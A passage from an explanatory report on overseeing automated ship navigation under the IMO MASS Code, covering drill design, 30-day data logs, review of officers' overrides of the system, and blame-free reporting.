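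Officers in a simulator expect trouble. If 20% of recommendations are wrong in drills but only 1% are wrong at sea, the drills will probably overstate how many errors the officers would catch on a quiet night. Hiding a few wrong recommendations in long, uneventful sessions would be a better test but take more simulator time.

IMO does not accept simulation as a replacement for full-scale tests. The company should therefore also test the override and the loss of the link on the ship, in open water.

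### Logs, reviews and blame

Under paragraph 9.10 of the MASS Code, IMO expects a ship to store its data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to restore a complete record of its operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. Data stored on board should be protected during an accident and retrievable afterwards.

A thirty-day log may be enough to begin an accident investigation, but it is too short for learning from disagreements. If an officer overrides the system about once a month, the log will usually hold only one of that officer's overrides. The company should copy every disagreement into a separate file and keep it for years.

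The log also does not record what the officer saw. If the fishing boats never appeared on radar or camera, the data will show a master cancelling a sound manoeuvre for no apparent reason. The master's account may be the only evidence that the boats were there.

Reviewing every override is feasible. If 30 ships each had two overrides a week, the company would have about 3,100 a year to review, which at half an hour each is roughly one full-time job. The reviewer should first judge each decision without knowing how the encounter ended, because a bad decision can end well. The company should also check a random sample of cases in which the officer followed the system, because reviewing only overrides would miss wrong advice that officers accepted.

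These reviews depend on officers being honest about their mistakes. Suppose 60 of 100 overrides were sound and 40 mistaken. Officers who fear for their jobs might explain all the sound ones fully but only 10 of the mistaken ones. The company would then have 70 useful accounts, of which 86% described sound decisions, and might give its officers more authority than their record justified.

Under blame-free reporting, the company promises not to punish officers for honest mistakes they report, though it can still act against recklessness or concealment. It cannot make that promise for anyone else. Paragraph 9.10.5 allows the flag state and accident investigators to request the logged data, so officers who had to write their reasons into the log might write them with a court in mind. Keeping these reasons separately and without names would help a little, but a court might still demand them, and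 on a ship with three watchkeeping officers, the time of an entry is enough to identify who wrote it.
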